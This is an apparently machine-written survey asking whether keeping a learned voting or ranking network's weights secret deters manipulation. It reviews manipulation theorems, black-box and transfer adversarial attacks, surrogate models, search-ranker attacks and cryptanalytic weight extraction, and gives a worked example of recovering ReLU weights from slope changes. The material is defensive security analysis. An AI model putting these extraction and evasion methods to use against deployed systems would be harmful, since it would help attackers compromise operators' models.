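Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, assume that every voter's true ranking is random, with all rankings equally likely. They define the manipulation power $M_i$ of voter $i$ as the probability that a second, randomly chosen ranking would give her a better result than her true one. They call a rule $\epsilon$-far from dictatorship if turning it into one would mean changing the winner in at least a fraction $\epsilon$ of profiles. For three candidates and $n$ voters, they proved that

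$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_i \ge C\epsilon^6$$

for any rule that is $\epsilon$-far both from dictatorship and from having only two possible winners, where $C$ is a positive constant. The bound improves to a multiple of $\epsilon^2$ if the rule is neutral, meaning that it treats all candidates alike.

Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, proved a similar result for neutral rules with four or more candidates. Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, removed the neutrality condition. They point out that a search engine that combines rankings of web pages may have to exclude some pages, for instance in child-safe mode, so it can't treat them all alike. Their result also covers voting networks not designed to treat candidates equally.

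These theorems responded to the idea that computational difficulty could protect elections from manipulation. Earlier researchers had designed voting rules under which a profitable misreport is extremely hard to find in the worst case. Isaksson and colleagues reply that when votes are random, a single voter with black-box access can manipulate efficiently with positive probability by trying random changes to her vote until one works.

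This result assumes black-box access, which here means that the voter can run the rule on any profile she likes, including the real one, so it doesn't prove that secrecy fails. If she can't test her changes, a random one is more likely to hurt her than help her. Under plurality with three candidates and many random voters, it hurts her about seven times as often as it helps. Her honest vote goes to her favourite, so moving it can help only when the other two candidates are in contention, and even then a random change may give her vote to the one she likes less.

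"Efficiently" is also a weak claim. It means only that the number of attempts grows polynomially with the numbers of voters and candidates, and the polynomials here are enormous. For ten voters, four candidates and $\epsilon = 0.1$, Isaksson and colleagues' bound guarantees only that about one profile in $10^{27}$ is manipulable. The bound without neutrality guarantees about one in $10^{221}$. Mossel and Rácz say that their bound isn't tight and that they didn't try to optimise it. These theorems show that opportunities for manipulation can't become exponentially rare, but their bounds are too loose for estimating the risk in a particular election.

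Friedgut and colleagues note that under plurality, the fraction of profiles in which any single voter can gain shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. With three candidates and a fixed order for breaking ties, a standard approximation gives about $1.5/\sqrt{n}$, or 5% of elections with 1,000 voters and 0.15% with a million. These opportunities come from near-ties, which are unusually common when votes are uniformly random. If each of 1,000 voters instead independently supports the three candidates with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, the figure falls to roughly one in 20,000.

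The assumed distribution of votes therefore matters a great deal. Friedgut and colleagues observe that no such theorem can hold for every distribution, since a community's preferences might produce only profiles in which nobody can gain by manipulation. They add that even when a few voters can gain, most may not be able to. But contested elections are often close, and an attacker may target only those.

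### How many queries replace the weights

Isaksson and colleagues give the attacker as many queries as she needs. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) studies how many queries an attacker needs. It considers classifiers with two classes and an attacker who may change each input by a small amount. The query complexity is the smallest number of decision queries that lets a black-box attacker get half the fraction of inputs misclassified that an attacker with the complete model could, with 99% probability over the training data. The black-box attacker must make all her queries before she attacks.

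This attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task and the training method, but not the training examples. If she also knew the examples, and the training involved no randomness, she could train an identical model herself without making any queries. An operator who withholds the weights but publishes the data and a fully repeatable training procedure therefore doesn't keep the model secret from an attacker with enough computing power to run that procedure.

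Their main theorem rests on a counting argument. Each query has only two possible answers, so $q$ queries can distinguish at most $2^q$ cases. If each plan of attack works against only a small share of the models that training might have produced, the attacker needs many queries to choose the right plan. Głuch and Urbanke summarise this in the rule of thumb that a model is safer when the boundary between its classes is harder to predict.

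One example uses data spread along two parallel lines, one for each class. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the class of the closest training example, so its boundary bends according to where the examples fall. Learning one stretch of the boundary doesn't help an attacker find the rest, so she needs a number of queries proportional to the number of training examples. A linear classifier separates the same data with one straight line. She can determine that line by finding two points on it with binary search, and the number of queries doesn't depend on the size of the training set.

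Scoring rules resemble the linear classifier. In the four-candidate example, a voter who can submit trial profiles can create informative elections instead of waiting for them. If she enters BACD twice and ACDB once, A gets $1 + 2a$ points and B gets 2, so A wins only if $a$ is at least 1/2. If she can add as many trial ballots as she likes, each further profile can halve the remaining range. Ten queries then locate $a$ to within about 0.001, and another ten do the same for $b$. If a neural network has learned approximately a scoring rule, she could probably learn most of its behaviour almost as quickly, however many weights it has, but its small departures from the rule would take longer to find.

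The only neural networks that Głuch and Urbanke analyse have a single hidden layer that squares its inputs. For a task with $d$-dimensional data, they argue, relying partly on conjectures, that an attacker needs at least on the order of $d$ queries, and they expect about $d^2$ to be enough. They also prove, for a broad class of learning methods, that more accurate classifiers take more queries to attack, but the guaranteed minimum grows slowly with accuracy. If a classifier errs on one input in a million and a white-box attacker could fool it on half of all inputs, that minimum is at best about 17 queries.

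One defence adds randomness to any accurate classifier and at most doubles its error rate. The number of queries it is guaranteed to withstand falls as the attacker is allowed larger changes, and the guarantee is worthless once those changes are as large as the gap between the two classes. A voter may rewrite her whole ballot, so this defence offers the network's operator very little.

### When secrecy harms the operator

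Głuch and Urbanke count an attacker's failure as a success for the defender. That makes sense for altered photographs, but it can be wrong when honest people also have to adapt to the rule.

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, study a firm, such as a bank, that accepts or rejects applicants. Applicants can change their features at a cost, for example by opening more credit cards, and the change doesn't affect whether they would repay. If the firm publishes its classifier $f$, they respond to $f$. If it keeps $f$ secret, they estimate it from examples, such as friends' applications and their outcomes, and respond to their estimate $\hat f$. The price of opacity is the difference between the firm's error rates in the two cases:

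$$\text{POP} = \text{err}(f, \hat f) - \text{err}(f, f).$$

Suppose each applicant has a single score, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those with scores of at least 0 are qualified. Raising a score by one point takes one unit of effort, and acceptance is worth just enough that applicants will raise their scores by up to two points. A firm that expects this sets its threshold at 2. If it publishes the threshold, every qualified applicant below 2 raises her score to 2, no unqualified applicant finds it worthwhile to do so, and the firm makes no errors.

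Suppose the firm keeps the threshold secret and applicants estimate it at 1.9. Qualified applicants who score below 1.9 raise their scores to 1.9. The firm rejects all of them, along with those between 1.9 and 2, who think they are already safe. The error rate rises from zero to 48%. If applicants had guessed 2.1 instead, only those with scores between 0 and 0.1 would have given up, and the error rate would have been 4%.

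Ghalme and colleagues define the enlargement set as the people whose outcome depends on whether the firm publishes its classifier. They prove that everyone in this set would be accepted under a published classifier and is rejected under a secret one. The price of opacity is positive whenever the set's share of the population is more than twice the firm's error rate under publication. Secrecy can correct only errors that the firm would make under publication, so if the set is that large, the new errors must outnumber the corrected ones.

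In a simulation of a setting like this one, the price of opacity was about 0.5 when applicants saw only a few examples. It levelled off at about 0.3 once they saw around 100, even though their estimates of the classifier were very accurate by then. It probably stayed there because some applicants always guess slightly too low.

They then simulated how applicants would try to game a classifier designed to withstand gaming, using 20,222 real loan requests from the lending site Prosper. Secrecy lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants saw few examples, and by about 4 points even when each saw 4,096. With few examples, the firm rejected about half of the qualified applicants it would have accepted under a published classifier. Well-connected applicants did better because they had more friends to learn from. The labels were Prosper's own risk grades rather than a record of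 who repaid.

Secrecy can sometimes help the firm. Ghalme and colleagues give an example with a different distribution of applicants in which the price of opacity stays clearly negative, and a naive firm that keeps its classifier secret can even do better than the best transparent firm. In the one-score example, suppose the firm ignores gaming and sets its threshold at 0. If it publishes the threshold, all the unqualified applicants with scores above −2 raise them to 0 and get in, and the error rate is 48%. If it keeps the threshold secret and these applicants guess that it is −0.1, they raise their scores only that far and are rejected, so the firm makes no errors.

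The two firms differ in whether they adjusted for gaming in advance. The first firm did, but its adjustment worked only if applicants responded as it expected, and secrecy made their responses unpredictable. Ghalme and colleagues show that a firm that can predict what applicants will believe about a secret classifier can train for those beliefs instead, although they think it unrealistic that a firm would know them.

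Learned aggregators could face the same choice. Secrecy seems more likely to help a voting network trained on honest ballots than one trained against strategic voters who respond to its current weights, as Li and colleagues' network was. If real voters have to guess the weights, the second network may be adjusting for misreports that nobody submits. This is only an analogy, because a voting network doesn't accept or reject applicants, and nobody has to misreport to get a fair result from it.

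### Assumptions that a real aggregator breaks

The work on learning and on queries implies that how hard it is for an outsider to learn the rule depends on how complicated the rule's behaviour is. If a network acts like a simple rule, a voter can learn most of what they need from its results, and withholding the weights mainly hides where it departs from that simple rule. Ghalme and colleagues add that voters can act on their guesses before they have learned a rule perfectly, so an operator can't assume that people will vote honestly because the rule is secret.

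Each theory relies on conditions that a real system may not meet. The limits on how rare manipulation can be depend on votes being uniformly random, but real opinions cluster, which can make profitable misreports much rarer, or more common if the clusters are evenly matched. The argument for black-box manipulation relies on free queries, but an operator can refuse them or charge for them. A voter who learns from past elections needs to know which family the rule belongs to, and the rule has to stay roughly the same, as it probably would if the operator retrained the network towards the same objective.

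Friedgut and colleagues also count a misreport as profitable if it improves the result for the voter, given how everyone else actually votes. Their figures, like the regret figures for auctions, therefore don't account for how hard it is to guess the other ballots.

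## What experiments on other neural networks show about the gap

Most of the direct evidence on what attackers gain from the weights comes from image classifiers, which label pictures, and neural search rankers, which sort web pages by relevance to a query. Neither takes in votes or bids, so the results apply to learned aggregators only by analogy. They matter here mainly because they measure how well an attacker can do with a surrogate, which may be all a participant has if the operator answers no queries.

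### Why attacks transfer

An image altered to fool one neural network often fools another that was trained separately and has different weights. The usual explanation is that networks trained on similar data learn similar features and draw the boundaries between classes in similar places. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, adds that the attack itself has to generalise. A change that exploits a peculiarity of the surrogate (the network used to design the attack) won't work on a target that lacks it.

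For small changes, the similarity that matters is the angle between the two models' gradients. Write $g_s$ for the gradient of the attacker's objective on the surrogate and $g_t$ for its gradient on the target. If the attacker moves the input a small distance $\epsilon$ along $g_s$, her objective on the target improves by roughly

$$\epsilon\,\frac{g_s \cdot g_t}{\|g_s\|} = \epsilon\,\|g_t\|\cos\theta,$$

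where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradients. With the weights, she would move along $g_t$ and gain $\epsilon\|g_t\|$. The transferred step is therefore worth $\cos\theta$ times the white-box step: all of it if the gradients line up, half if they are 60 degrees apart, and nothing if they are at right angles. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022), in *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, compared pairs of image networks by their outputs, their internal features and their gradients, and found that the similarity of the gradients best predicted how vulnerable the target was.

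An attacker can also look for a change that fools several surrogates at once. Such a change is less likely to depend on a quirk of any one network.

### Surrogates built from queries

The early transfer attacks needed surprisingly little access. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) trained surrogates on a target's answers. The attacker starts with a small set of inputs, say 100, and asks the target to label them. She trains a surrogate on the labels, then adds a slightly shifted copy of each input, moved in a direction that strongly affects the surrogate's answer, and asks the target to label the copies. Each round doubles the set, so three rounds bring it to 800.

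With surrogates trained on 800 queries, the attack succeeded 96.19% of the time against a model hosted by Amazon and 88.94% of the time against one hosted by Google. Ten rounds of doubling would take 102,400 queries, but Papernot and colleagues cut this to 3,600 by keeping only a sample of the new inputs in the later rounds, which made the surrogate somewhat less accurate. The attacker trains the surrogate once and can then use it to attack as many images as she likes.

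The surrogate didn't have to be the same kind of model as the target. In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow found that neural networks and logistic regression, a much simpler method, could each serve as a surrogate for every type of classifier they studied except decision trees.

These success rates probably overstate what an outsider could do. Ilyas and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, point out that the Google service in the earlier work let customers train models on their own data, so researchers attacking it could know what the target had learned from. Ilyas and colleagues instead attacked Google's ready-made image-recognition service, which Google had trained on large amounts of its own data, and they assumed no knowledge of its architecture, training or dataset. They describe earlier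 work by Liu and colleagues, who used ensembles of surrogates and also assumed no knowledge of the target or its data.

Later researchers combined surrogates with queries in what Suya and colleagues call hybrid attacks. Some use the surrogate to choose a promising starting point or direction, then refine the attack by querying the target. Others use the target's outputs to improve the surrogate before transferring attacks from it to the target.

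### What the training data is worth

In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) varied how much of the target's training data the attacker held. The target was an ordinary network that classified 92.8% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Except in the last case, the attacker could also use the target to label images for training the surrogate. The table gives the target's accuracy on images altered with the most effective transfer attack, first when the attacker would accept any wrong label and then when she wanted a particular one.

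| Training data held | Could query the target | Accuracy, any wrong label | Accuracy, particular wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Yes | 79.3% | 97.6% |
| 25% | Yes | 59.7% | 91.0% |
| 50% | Yes | 42.6% | 82.6% |
| 75% | Yes | 39.2% | 82.2% |
| 100% | Yes | 25.9% | 77.7% |
| 100% | No | 38.4% | 85.3% |

An attacker who had all the training data but could not query the network did about as well as one who had three-quarters of the data and could. If the data were already public, the operator would therefore have gained little by refusing queries. Withholding the data would have helped much more, since the attacker with 1% of it did far worse than the others, even though she could generate extra images and have the target label them.

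The choice of attack mattered even more than the data. When Mahmood and colleagues gave the attacker all the data and queries but switched to the Carlini–Wagner attack, the target's accuracy stayed at 98.6% instead of falling to 25.9%. Accuracy can exceed 92.8% here, presumably because the attacks started from images that the network already classified correctly. Carlini–Wagner is a strong white-box method, but it searches for the smallest change that fools the surrogate. It therefore probably stops just past the surrogate's boundary, where a slightly different target still classifies the image correctly.

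Mahmood and colleagues also tested nine published defences. Against the attacker with all the data, seven raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than 25 percentage points. The most effective defence raised it by 66.7 points but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 17 points. This defence runs several classifiers, gives each its own secret transformation of the image, and rejects the image as an attack unless they all agree. Secrecy seems to have helped here, though Mahmood and colleagues partly credit the rejections, which leave the attacker with fewer labels for training her surrogate. An election can't easily reject inputs this way, because it has to accept every valid ballot.

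### When a black-box attack beats a white-box one

Mahmood and colleagues warn that a network can withstand white-box attacks and still fall to black-box ones. This can happen when the white-box attacks rely on gradients and the network's gradients are useless. However, a network that resists the best possible white-box attacker also resists black-box attackers, because the white-box attacker can run any black-box attack on her own copy of the model.

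The three-candidate aggregator from earlier, which adds up scores, doubles the totals and applies softmax, can illustrate this if it first rounds every score to the nearest tenth. A tiny change to the honest ballot (1, 0.8, 0) disappears in the rounding, so all the slopes are zero. A voter who uses her copy of the weights only to follow gradients therefore finds no way to gain, while a voter without the weights who tries (1, 1, 0) finds the full gain of 0.033. Going by these two attempts, publishing the weights would appear to make no difference to safety, or even to improve it.

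The image defences that Athalye and colleagues broke had made gradients useless in similar ways. Some included steps like rounding that have no useful slope. Others added randomness, which made any single measurement of the gradient unreliable, or chained together so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. The networks were still vulnerable. For steps like rounding, Athalye and colleagues ran the model normally but computed the gradient as though the step returned its input unchanged. In the voting example, this restores the original slopes of 0.090, 0.178 and −0.267. One step along them leads to (1, 0.978, 0), which rounds to the best ballot.

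Repairs of this kind left six of the defences with between 0% and 9% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues list a black-box attack that outperforms a white-box one as a warning sign that something is hiding the gradients. A small measured gap between the two therefore doesn't establish that access to the weights helps an attacker little, because the white-box attack may have been poor.

The black-box attacks in a comparison can also be weak. Suya and colleagues studied systems that return scores for only the few most likely labels. Their attack was the strongest yet for that setting, but it did worse than existing attacks that see only the top label. The extra scores can't make an attacker weaker, since she can ignore them. The likely reason for the worse result is that researchers have put much more work into attacks that use only the label.

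Some published comparisons also give a new attack more information than the attacks it is compared with. In one such case, Suya and colleagues let the older attack use surrogate models too, which overturned the claim that the newer one was better. They also object to giving every transfer attack the same number of steps, because a real attacker has limited time. Under an equal time limit, attacks with faster steps can complete more of them and succeed more often.

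### Targets trained to resist attack

Adversarial training generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. It was one of the two defences in Athalye and colleagues' study that didn't hide gradients, and it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against an attacker with the weights. It also seems to make transfer harder. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani (2024) tested 13 popular black-box attacks and found that even the most advanced ones struggled against simple adversarially trained models. Models built to resist strong white-box attacks also resisted black-box attacks better. Djilani argues that earlier benchmarks were misleading because they mostly used weak defences.

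Djilani also found that transfer depends heavily on whether the surrogate's robustness matches the target's. An attacker who trains an ordinary surrogate may therefore fail against a hardened target, but if the operator publishes the training method, the attacker can harden the surrogate the same way. This might also apply to a voting network like the one Li and colleagues trained against strategic voters. A participant who knew about this training would presumably do better with a surrogate trained the same way.

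### Publishing a relative of a private model

A company may keep its full model on a server and publish a smaller version that runs on phones. Hong and colleagues measured how much the smaller version helps someone attack the private one. The target was ResNet50, an image network, trained on CIFAR-10 or on ImageNet, which has larger pictures and 1,000 classes. The attack estimates the target's gradient from score queries, using the attacker's own model as a guide. The researchers varied only the attacker's model and kept the target, the 1,000 test images, the size of the permitted changes and the limit of 4,000 queries per image the same, so their experiments come close to a fair comparison of attackers with and without the weights.

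| Model the attacker holds | CIFAR-10: average queries | CIFAR-10: success | ImageNet: average queries | ImageNet: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the target | 14 | 100% | 12 | 100% |
| Copy with numbers stored less precisely | 14 | 100% | 12 | 100% |
| Copy with some connections removed | 15 | 100% | 601 | 88% |
| New ResNet50 trained on the same data | 864 | 82% | 650 | 87% |
| MobileNetV2 trained on the same data | 656 | 87% | 1,841 | 57% |
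| None | 3,047 | 28% | 2,559 | 38% |

An attacker with an exact copy of the weights needed, on average, about 200 times fewer queries than one with no model. But an attacker who trained her own network on the same data still got most of the way to a perfect success rate. If the averages count each failure as 4,000 queries, which would fit the figures, her successful attacks on CIFAR-10 took about 175 queries each, compared with about 600 with no model.

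Hong and colleagues also tested transfer with no queries at all. They divided the accuracy that the target lost to transferred images by the accuracy it lost to images made with its own weights:

$$\text{relative fooling rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy lost to the transfer attack}}{\text{accuracy lost to the white-box attack}}.$$

With a newly trained ResNet50 and an attack that takes ten small gradient steps, the rate was 0.66 on CIFAR-10 and 0.74 on ImageNet. An attacker who had no access to the weights and made no queries could therefore do roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the damage she could do with the weights. The rates for a single-step attack were much lower, at 0.17 on CIFAR-10 and 0.34 on ImageNet. Architecture also mattered, at least on ImageNet, where the ten-step attack had a rate of only 0.35 for MobileNetV2.

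Publishing a compressed copy of a network can help an attacker nearly as much as publishing the original. Storing the network's numbers less precisely hardly changes its behaviour, so it offered no protection. Further training offered little. Hong and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 network for another 200 passes through the data, and attacks that used the resulting model still transferred to the original almost perfectly. The average number of queries rose only from 20 to 70. An operator who publishes a voting network and then fine-tunes a private version from it may likewise leave the private version vulnerable to attacks developed on the public one.

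One proposed defense is to train the public version to behave less like the private one. This reduced transfer by 50–80% and forced attackers to make two to ten times as many queries, but it didn't remove the risk. Training the public version from scratch, with different data and a different architecture, would give attackers nothing they couldn't have made themselves. But it requires running two separate projects, and the small model is usually less accurate.

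Attacks on commercial services had mixed results. Amazon's SageMaker Edge produced phone models that were functionally identical to the server models, and attacks succeeded nearly every time with fewer than 20 queries. On Google's AutoML, the phone model didn't help with the query attack, which succeeded on 20% of images with it and 23% without it. Hong and colleagues couldn't compute gradients in Google's file format, so they used an approximation of the model. Google's server also accepted only whole-number pixel values, and rounding can erase a small change, though it would do little to stop a voter who moves a score from 0.8 to 1.

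### Search rankers

A neural ranker scores each page for a given query and sorts the pages by score. An attacker who owns one page edits its text so that it rises in the results. She is a little more like a voter than someone attacking an image classifier is, because she controls one entry in a competition and can't change the others. She is even more like someone writing a text for a reward model or judge model to score.

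An attacker can build a surrogate from ordinary search results. In *PRADA* (2022), the attacker sends queries to the target, treats the pages at the top of each list of results as relevant and the rest as irrelevant, and trains a language model to score the relevant pages higher. *Order-Disorder* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022) trains the surrogate on comparisons between pages in the returned lists, then uses it to write a short text that raises the rank of an irrelevant page when added to that page.

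A ranked list reveals the order of every pair of items in it. *Towards Imperceptible Document Manipulations against Neural Ranking Models* (2023) takes the top 29 pages for each query, which gives 406 pairs, so 200 queries yield 81,200 training comparisons. The same arithmetic applies to elections on a smaller scale. If an operator publishes a full ranking of ten candidates, each election reveals 45 comparisons, whereas naming only the winner reveals nine.

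*Topic-oriented Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models* (2023) ran the same attack both with a surrogate and with the target itself in the surrogate's place. The attacker wanted her page to rank higher for every query in a group of related queries. The experiment used two collections of web pages, MS MARCO and ClueWeb09, and two ways of editing the page.

| Attack | Success with the target's weights | Success with a surrogate |
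|---|---|---|
| Inserted phrase, MS MARCO | 49.8% | 48.6% |
| Inserted phrase, ClueWeb09 | 69.5% | 70.0% |
| Replaced words, MS MARCO | 40.8% | 40.1% |
| Replaced words, ClueWeb09 | 56.2% | 56.4% |

Having the weights made almost no difference, even though the surrogate was a somewhat worse ranker than the target. But this experiment mainly tests how good the surrogate was, because the white-box attacker used a method designed for attackers without the weights. A method designed to exploit the weights might have done better.

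*Multi-granular Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models* (2024) made the same kind of substitution with a newer attack, on a ranker distilled from ChatGPT, and described the black-box results as "competitive". When it used a surrogate trained on queries from a different source, which ranked pages 25.7% worse by a standard measure, the attack was weaker but still worked. An attacker may not need to imitate the target. *EMPRA* (2024) distinguishes attacks that learn to copy a particular ranker from those that use a generic ranker trained on public data, which the attacker can reuse when the target changes.

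The 2024 experiments on the ChatGPT-based ranker also included a much cruder method, in which the attacker overwrites part of the page with words from the search query. The attacker needs no weights, surrogate or trial queries, and assumes only that a search engine will favour pages containing the searched words. On low-ranked MS MARCO pages, with at most 25 words changed, this method raised 89.8% of the pages, by an average of 64 places. The sophisticated attack raised 95.6%, by an average of 85 places, and got 34.3% of them into the top ten, compared with 19.7% for the crude one.

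The surrogate helped much more with disguise. In a test on a mix of pages, a spam detector at its most lenient setting caught 40.3% of the crudely edited pages and 6.2% of those edited with the surrogate. A voter has less need for disguise, since exaggerated ballots are permitted. Her version of the crude approach is to give full marks to an acceptable candidate who can win. The ranker results suggest that this sort of general knowledge can provide much of the available gain.

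### What carries over to ballots

Surrogates should be at least as useful against voting networks as against image classifiers, because anyone can generate elections like Anil and Bao's and train a network similar to theirs, much as Hong and colleagues trained a new ResNet50. To protect a model by withholding its weights, an operator would also have to withhold compressed versions of it, and probably the training data.

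The main difference between these experiments and manipulation by a voter is that the experiments limit the attacker to small changes. Changes too slight for a person to notice often depend on fine details of a network that a surrogate may not share. A voter can make larger changes that exploit the rule the network has learned, and a surrogate trained for the same objective will probably have learned nearly the same rule.

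In the three-candidate example without rounding, suppose the voter's surrogate adds up the scores correctly but fails to double the totals. It gives B a 50% chance of winning under the voter's honest ballot, when the true chance is 67%. But (1, 1, 0) is the best ballot on both the surrogate and the real network, so the voter still gets the full gain of 0.033. She only needs to know which scores to raise and which to lower, and a rough surrogate can get that right. Experiments on learned auctions and judge models test transfer more directly.

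Adversarial training can't protect against changes this large, because a network that gave the same output whichever ballot a voter submitted would be ignoring her vote.

Other differences favour the operator. A voter needs the winner to change to a candidate she prefers. She is therefore more like an attacker who wants a particular wrong label than one who accepts any wrong label, and attacks aimed at a particular label transferred much less well in Mahmood and colleagues' experiments. She also has to guess the other ballots, whereas an image attacker knows the whole input. She gets one attempt per election, and a failed attempt may leave her worse off than voting honestly, while an image attacker usually loses little. A surrogate that works on 80% of images could therefore still be too unreliable for a voter, if her losses in the other 20% of cases outweighed her gains.

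## Whether withheld weights can be rebuilt or leak

The surrogates in those experiments only had to behave roughly like their targets. An attacker may want a closer copy, and withholding the weights fails if she gets one. She can train an imitation on the network's observed inputs and outputs, or try to work out the exact weights from well-chosen queries. She can also obtain the weight file itself, or a protected version that runs on a device she owns.

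### Imitation

Imitation requires the least access, since the attacker needs neither real data nor scores. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) compares six ways of imitating a language model, and in all of them the attacker sees only the model's text output. A participant could presumably use the same approach to imitate a model that drafts group statements, if she could submit enough sets of opinions.

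In 2019, the security researchers Will Pearce and Nick Landers built a copy of a scoring model used by Proofpoint, a company that filters email for businesses. Proofpoint's system wrote numerical scores into the headers of the messages it handled. The researchers collected these scores, trained their copy on them, and used it to learn what earned a message a better score. According to the public vulnerability record, CVE-2019-20634, an attacker could use such a copy to get malicious emails delivered. The operator of a voting network would take a similar risk by publishing each candidate's exact probability along with the winner.

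If the hidden model is simple enough, its decisions alone can reveal it. *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (2026) considers systems that make a linear prediction and then use it to choose the best option. Under certain conditions, any linear model that fits the choices in every situation must be the hidden one multiplied by a positive constant, which does not affect the choices. This resembles learning a scoring rule from past elections.

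Explanations can reveal more about a model than its results do. An operator might want to tell voters how the outcome would have changed if some ballots had been different. *Cutpurse* (2026) describes an earlier attack that uses such explanations to build copies of decision trees that behave exactly like the originals. Decision trees are much simpler than neural networks.

An imitation of a neural network usually matches the original on the kinds of input it was trained on and may differ elsewhere. Someone looking for ballots that the original handles strangely would therefore do better with its actual weights than with an imitation.

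### Reading weights from changes in slope

Exact recovery exploits abrupt changes in the slope of a network's output. In many neural networks, each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, sums the results and adds a constant. It then applies a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. As long as no neuron switches between zero and positive output, the network's output is a linear function of its input. When a neuron switches, the slope changes abruptly. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) used these changes to recover the weights in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*.

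Suppose a network with two inputs and two neurons computes

$$f(x,y) = 0.5\max(0,\,2x+4y-2) + \max(0,\,3x-y+0.6).$$

The attacker knows the network's layout but none of its weights. She holds $y$ at 0.3 and raises $x$ from 0. The output rises at a rate of 3 until $x$ reaches 0.4, then at a rate of 4, so a neuron must switch at the point (0.4, 0.3). She then measures the slope in $y$ on both sides of that point and finds it changes from −1 to 1.

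The slopes have changed by 1 in $x$ and 2 in $y$. The other neuron stayed on, so its contribution cancels out, and the weights of the neuron that switched must be in the ratio 1 to 2. The sum for the neuron that switched is zero at the switching point, which makes the constant −1. She has recovered $\max(0,\,x+2y-1)$, which always equals the first term of the formula. She can't tell that the original weights were 2 and 4, but both versions give the same output.

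She still has to find out which side of the switching point the neuron is active on, because $\max(0,\,1-x-2y)$ would produce the same change in slope. Once she has found the other neuron's weights in the same way, she can move in a direction that keeps that neuron's sum constant, such as raising $y$ by three times as much as $x$. From the switching point, the output rises in that direction and stays the same in the opposite direction, so the first neuron is off on the opposite side.

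With a deeper network, the attacker recovers the first layer, uses it to calculate what the second layer receives, and repeats the process. Each layer is harder to recover than the last. She can't set the second layer's inputs freely, and on average about half of the neurons are off for any given input, so she learns nothing from that input about the weights that follow them. Small errors also grow from layer to layer. In the 2020 experiments, an error of about $10^{-6}$ in the first layer became $10^{-4}$ in the second, which could prevent recovery of the third, so the attack needed an extra step to refine its estimates.

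The largest network in those experiments had 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 neurons, and 100,480 weights. The attack took about 3 million queries and less than an hour, and the copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 0.00000003. At the 1,800 requests a minute that Google's image service allowed, the queries alone would take a little over a day. The attacker knew the network's layout, could submit any numbers as input, and saw the raw output to 64-bit precision.

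### The size of network that attackers have recovered

Some later papers report recovering much larger networks, but not from queries alone. Canales-Martínez, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, applied their method to a network with about 1.2 million parameters. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, point out that this experiment started from the weights' absolute values and recovered only their signs, and that earlier attacks could barely get past the third layer in practice. Their own attack recovered almost all the weights of networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each. The largest of these networks had about 25,000 weights. On 73% of the input space, the copy's output was within about 0.04% of the original's.

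An attacker who sees only the decision can't measure slopes directly, but she can follow the boundary where the decision changes. This boundary is flat except where a neuron switches, and there it bends. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024), Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues used these bends to attack a network with 935,370 parameters. Their attack was a proof of concept, because for each layer they assumed that they had already recovered the earlier ones perfectly, and they calculated some quantities from the network itself that a real attacker would have to estimate with queries.

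Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, report what they believe is the first complete recovery of deep networks trained on data from the networks' decisions alone. Their networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons and about 14,000 parameters. The copies made the same decision as the originals on 98.5% to 100% of random test inputs. Recovery took about 5 billion queries with four hidden layers and about 106 billion with six. At 1,800 queries a minute, these would take nearly six years and more than a century, respectively.

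| Attack | What the attacker sees | Hidden layers | Parameters | Recovered from queries alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | Raw output | 1 | 100,480 | Yes |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues, 2023 | Raw output | 8 | About 1.2 million | No |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2024 | Decision | 4 | 935,370 | No |
| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | Raw output | 8 | About 25,000 | Almost all weights |
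| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | Decision | 4 or 6 | About 14,000 | All but rarely active neurons |

Anil and Bao's voting networks had roughly 10 million weights, about 100 times as many as the largest network in the table that an attacker has fully recovered from queries. A smaller voting network might have between 100,000 and a million. The only complete recovery in that range is of a network with about 100,000 weights, one hidden layer and raw outputs. None of these attacks completely recovers a deep network of that size, with or without access to scores.

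Rebuilding the weights faces obstacles besides their number. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), Ito, Miura and Todo show that a single neuron that is almost always on can block a decision-only attack, and that finding inputs at which it switches gets exponentially harder with depth. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) notes that the query attacks depend on high-precision arithmetic, typically 64-bit, and on small or simple networks, so they don't apply to the larger 16-bit image networks it studies. Li and colleagues' graph network also has a different layout from the fully connected networks in the table.

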